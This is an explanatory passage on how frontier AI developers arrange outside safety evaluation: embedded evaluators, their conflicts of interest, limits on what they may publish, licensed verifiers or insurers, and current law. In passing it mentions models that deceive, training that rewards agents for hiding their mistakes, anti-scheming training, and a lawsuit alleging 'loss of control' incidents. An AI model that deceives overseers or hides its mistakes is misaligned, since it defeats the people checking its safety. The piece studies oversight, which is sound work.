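Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the task, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but concedes that this is not the right way to fund the work in the long term. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, neither of which existed when it signed the agreement. The arrangement is not exclusive, and ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic was also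 talking to METR and other non-profits about pilots that the non-profits would pay for themselves.

METR's independence is also in dispute. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

### The evaluators' conditions and their own conflicts

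On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it by then, and the number later passed 200. The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they write. They also say an evaluating organisation should not belong to a frontier AI company, take orders from one, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on the findings.

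Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic's payments may still meet the condition about money, because the letter rules out only payments that depend on what the evaluator finds. A fixed fee would be allowed, even though the evaluator might hope for a contract renewal.

The signatories also want developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would make a lenient report easier to spot, provided the organisations examined the same questions and didn't all depend on the same company's goodwill.

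The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the evaluators have conflicts of interest of their own, because many of the Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close links to the AI industry. Staff also move between these groups and the developers. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, is now one of OpenAI's four assessors.

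In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in it. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, so a developer could offer an evaluator a well-paid job during an evaluation. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor's control. It also can't remove the temptation for evaluators to write a mild report in the hope of being invited back.

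Bak-Coleman's point is that the standard would allow a corrupted report, and he can make it with evidence of ties and loopholes alone. There is also some direct evidence that evaluators' wish for future access affects what they write. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that when they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, they weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but they stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

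### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

OpenAI's assessors work under separate agreements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and office space. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

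Transluce controls the text of its report, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests overlook deception in such a model, it could not publish that finding.

The finding would still reach somebody above the managers concerned. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. When Transluce can't publish a finding, its position is much like that of an internal audit unit, since the board decides what happens next.

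Payment is a poor guide to independence in the other agreements too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI. Apollo Research had already helped OpenAI test its methods for training models not to scheme. That experience should help Apollo find weaknesses, but it may also have to judge methods it helped to test.

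Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore could not report a problem to Apollo in confidence.

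OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out its protocols, which also cover conflicts of interest, waiting periods and dispute resolution.

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators more freedom to publish than they first offered. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

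Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to conclude and publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could hold back a report by the evaluator it chose and pays. OpenAI says it removes confidential information from reports but does not seek to approve their full text. Evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

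Developers have good reason to want some control over the audit, because an embedded evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. But those secrets may also be evidence that the auditor needs to report. If a training task rewards agents for hiding their mistakes, for example, an auditor can hardly explain the problem without describing how the developer trains its models. At present, the developer usually decides how much detail the reader needs.

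### Licensed verifiers or insurers

A government could take part of that power away by licensing the auditors. Under the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", the state sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to work out the detailed rules. Developers must pay one of these organisations to oversee them. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a similar system, which the non-profit Fathom has turned into model legislation. In such bills the auditors are usually called independent verification organisations.

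Supporters argue that legislators and officials understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. In their view, private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their methods. The government can withdraw a verifier's licence if its clients turn out to be unsafe.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), objects that developers would still typically choose and pay their verifier. A strict verifier would risk losing clients to a lenient one, so competition could lower standards. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer stands to lose its own capital if it misjudges the risk.

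Suppose a developer must have $1 billion of insurance cover, and an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer needs an annual premium of $10 million to break even, ignoring its costs. If it has overlooked a weak monitor and the real chance is 3%, it will pay out an average of $30 million a year and lose $20 million. A verifier that overlooked the same monitor would keep its fee, at least until something went wrong.

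A supporter of licensing could reply that insurers have trouble pricing disasters that have never happened. Insurers set car premiums using data from millions of past accidents, but they have almost no claims for estimating the chance that an AI agent shuts down a power grid. An insurer's losses also stop at the limit of its cover or its capital. With $1 billion of cover, it loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for checks that matter only in the larger case. Insurance also covers only harm for which a court would hold the developer liable.

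The threat of losing a licence also does little to keep verifiers strict when disasters are rare, because a lax verifier could certify an unsafe developer for years before anybody noticed. The state would have to check the verifiers' work itself, for example by repeating some of their tests. It would then need the same expertise that private verifiers were meant to supply.

A pooled fund would deal with the incentive more directly. Every developer would pay into it, and a body that they don't control would assign the auditors. An auditor could then write a harsh report without losing work, and nobody would have to put a price on a catastrophe. Anthropic prefers pooled funding, but that only addresses who pays. For the auditor to be independent, the company would also have to let someone else choose it.

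### What the law requires

Few of these measures oblige a developer to accept an outside audit today:

| Measure | Internal checks, outside audit or disclosure | Force and timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Internal checks and incident reports to the authorities; the Commission may examine a model itself | Binding; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Internal checks, plus outside testing of models with exceptions | Developers choose whether to sign |
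| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | From 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Outside certification in return for protection from lawsuits | Would have been optional for developers; failed in the 2026 session |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors, with no duty on developers to hire one | 2025 draft |
| Connecticut's pilot | Outside certification that helps a company in court | Enacted in spring 2026 |
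| Federal FRONTIER Act | Audits by licensed verifiers | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal monitoring and an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can do this if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. No voluntary arrangement gives an auditor comparable power, but the Commission decides whether to use it, so a developer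 may never face such an evaluation.

The accompanying code of practice offers developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Gomez and colleagues point to commitment 8, under which a signatory must make somebody responsible for assuring the board that its risk management is adequate. An internal audit unit could do this, but the choice is left to the company. Signatories also agree to have qualified outsiders test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found no suitable evaluator.

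Illinois is the only state on this list that requires regular outside audits. SB 315 calls for annual independent audits from 2028. At the current pace of releases, a company may release several new models between audits, so each audit will provide more information about how the company manages its risks than about any particular model.

California's SB 813 would have offered developers a shield against some liability claims if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, according to AI Frontiers, but similar proposals are likely to return. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

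Connecticut has gone further with licensed verifiers than any other state, according to AI Frontiers. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court but not protect it completely. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A developer would still choose its verifier, but it would have less power to suppress findings because the overseers would receive them even if the public did not.

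A state can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reports. OpenAI's assessors have to ask for internal records, but in a lawsuit a court can order the company to produce them. But a trial may take years, and it concerns past conduct rather than the model the company is about to release.

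The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no such powers. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. According to NPR, they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work, who chooses the reviewer or what the reviewer may publish. OpenAI counts its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire towards its commitments under the accord. The accord does not prevent this, even though OpenAI approves the assessors' staff and decides what they can see.
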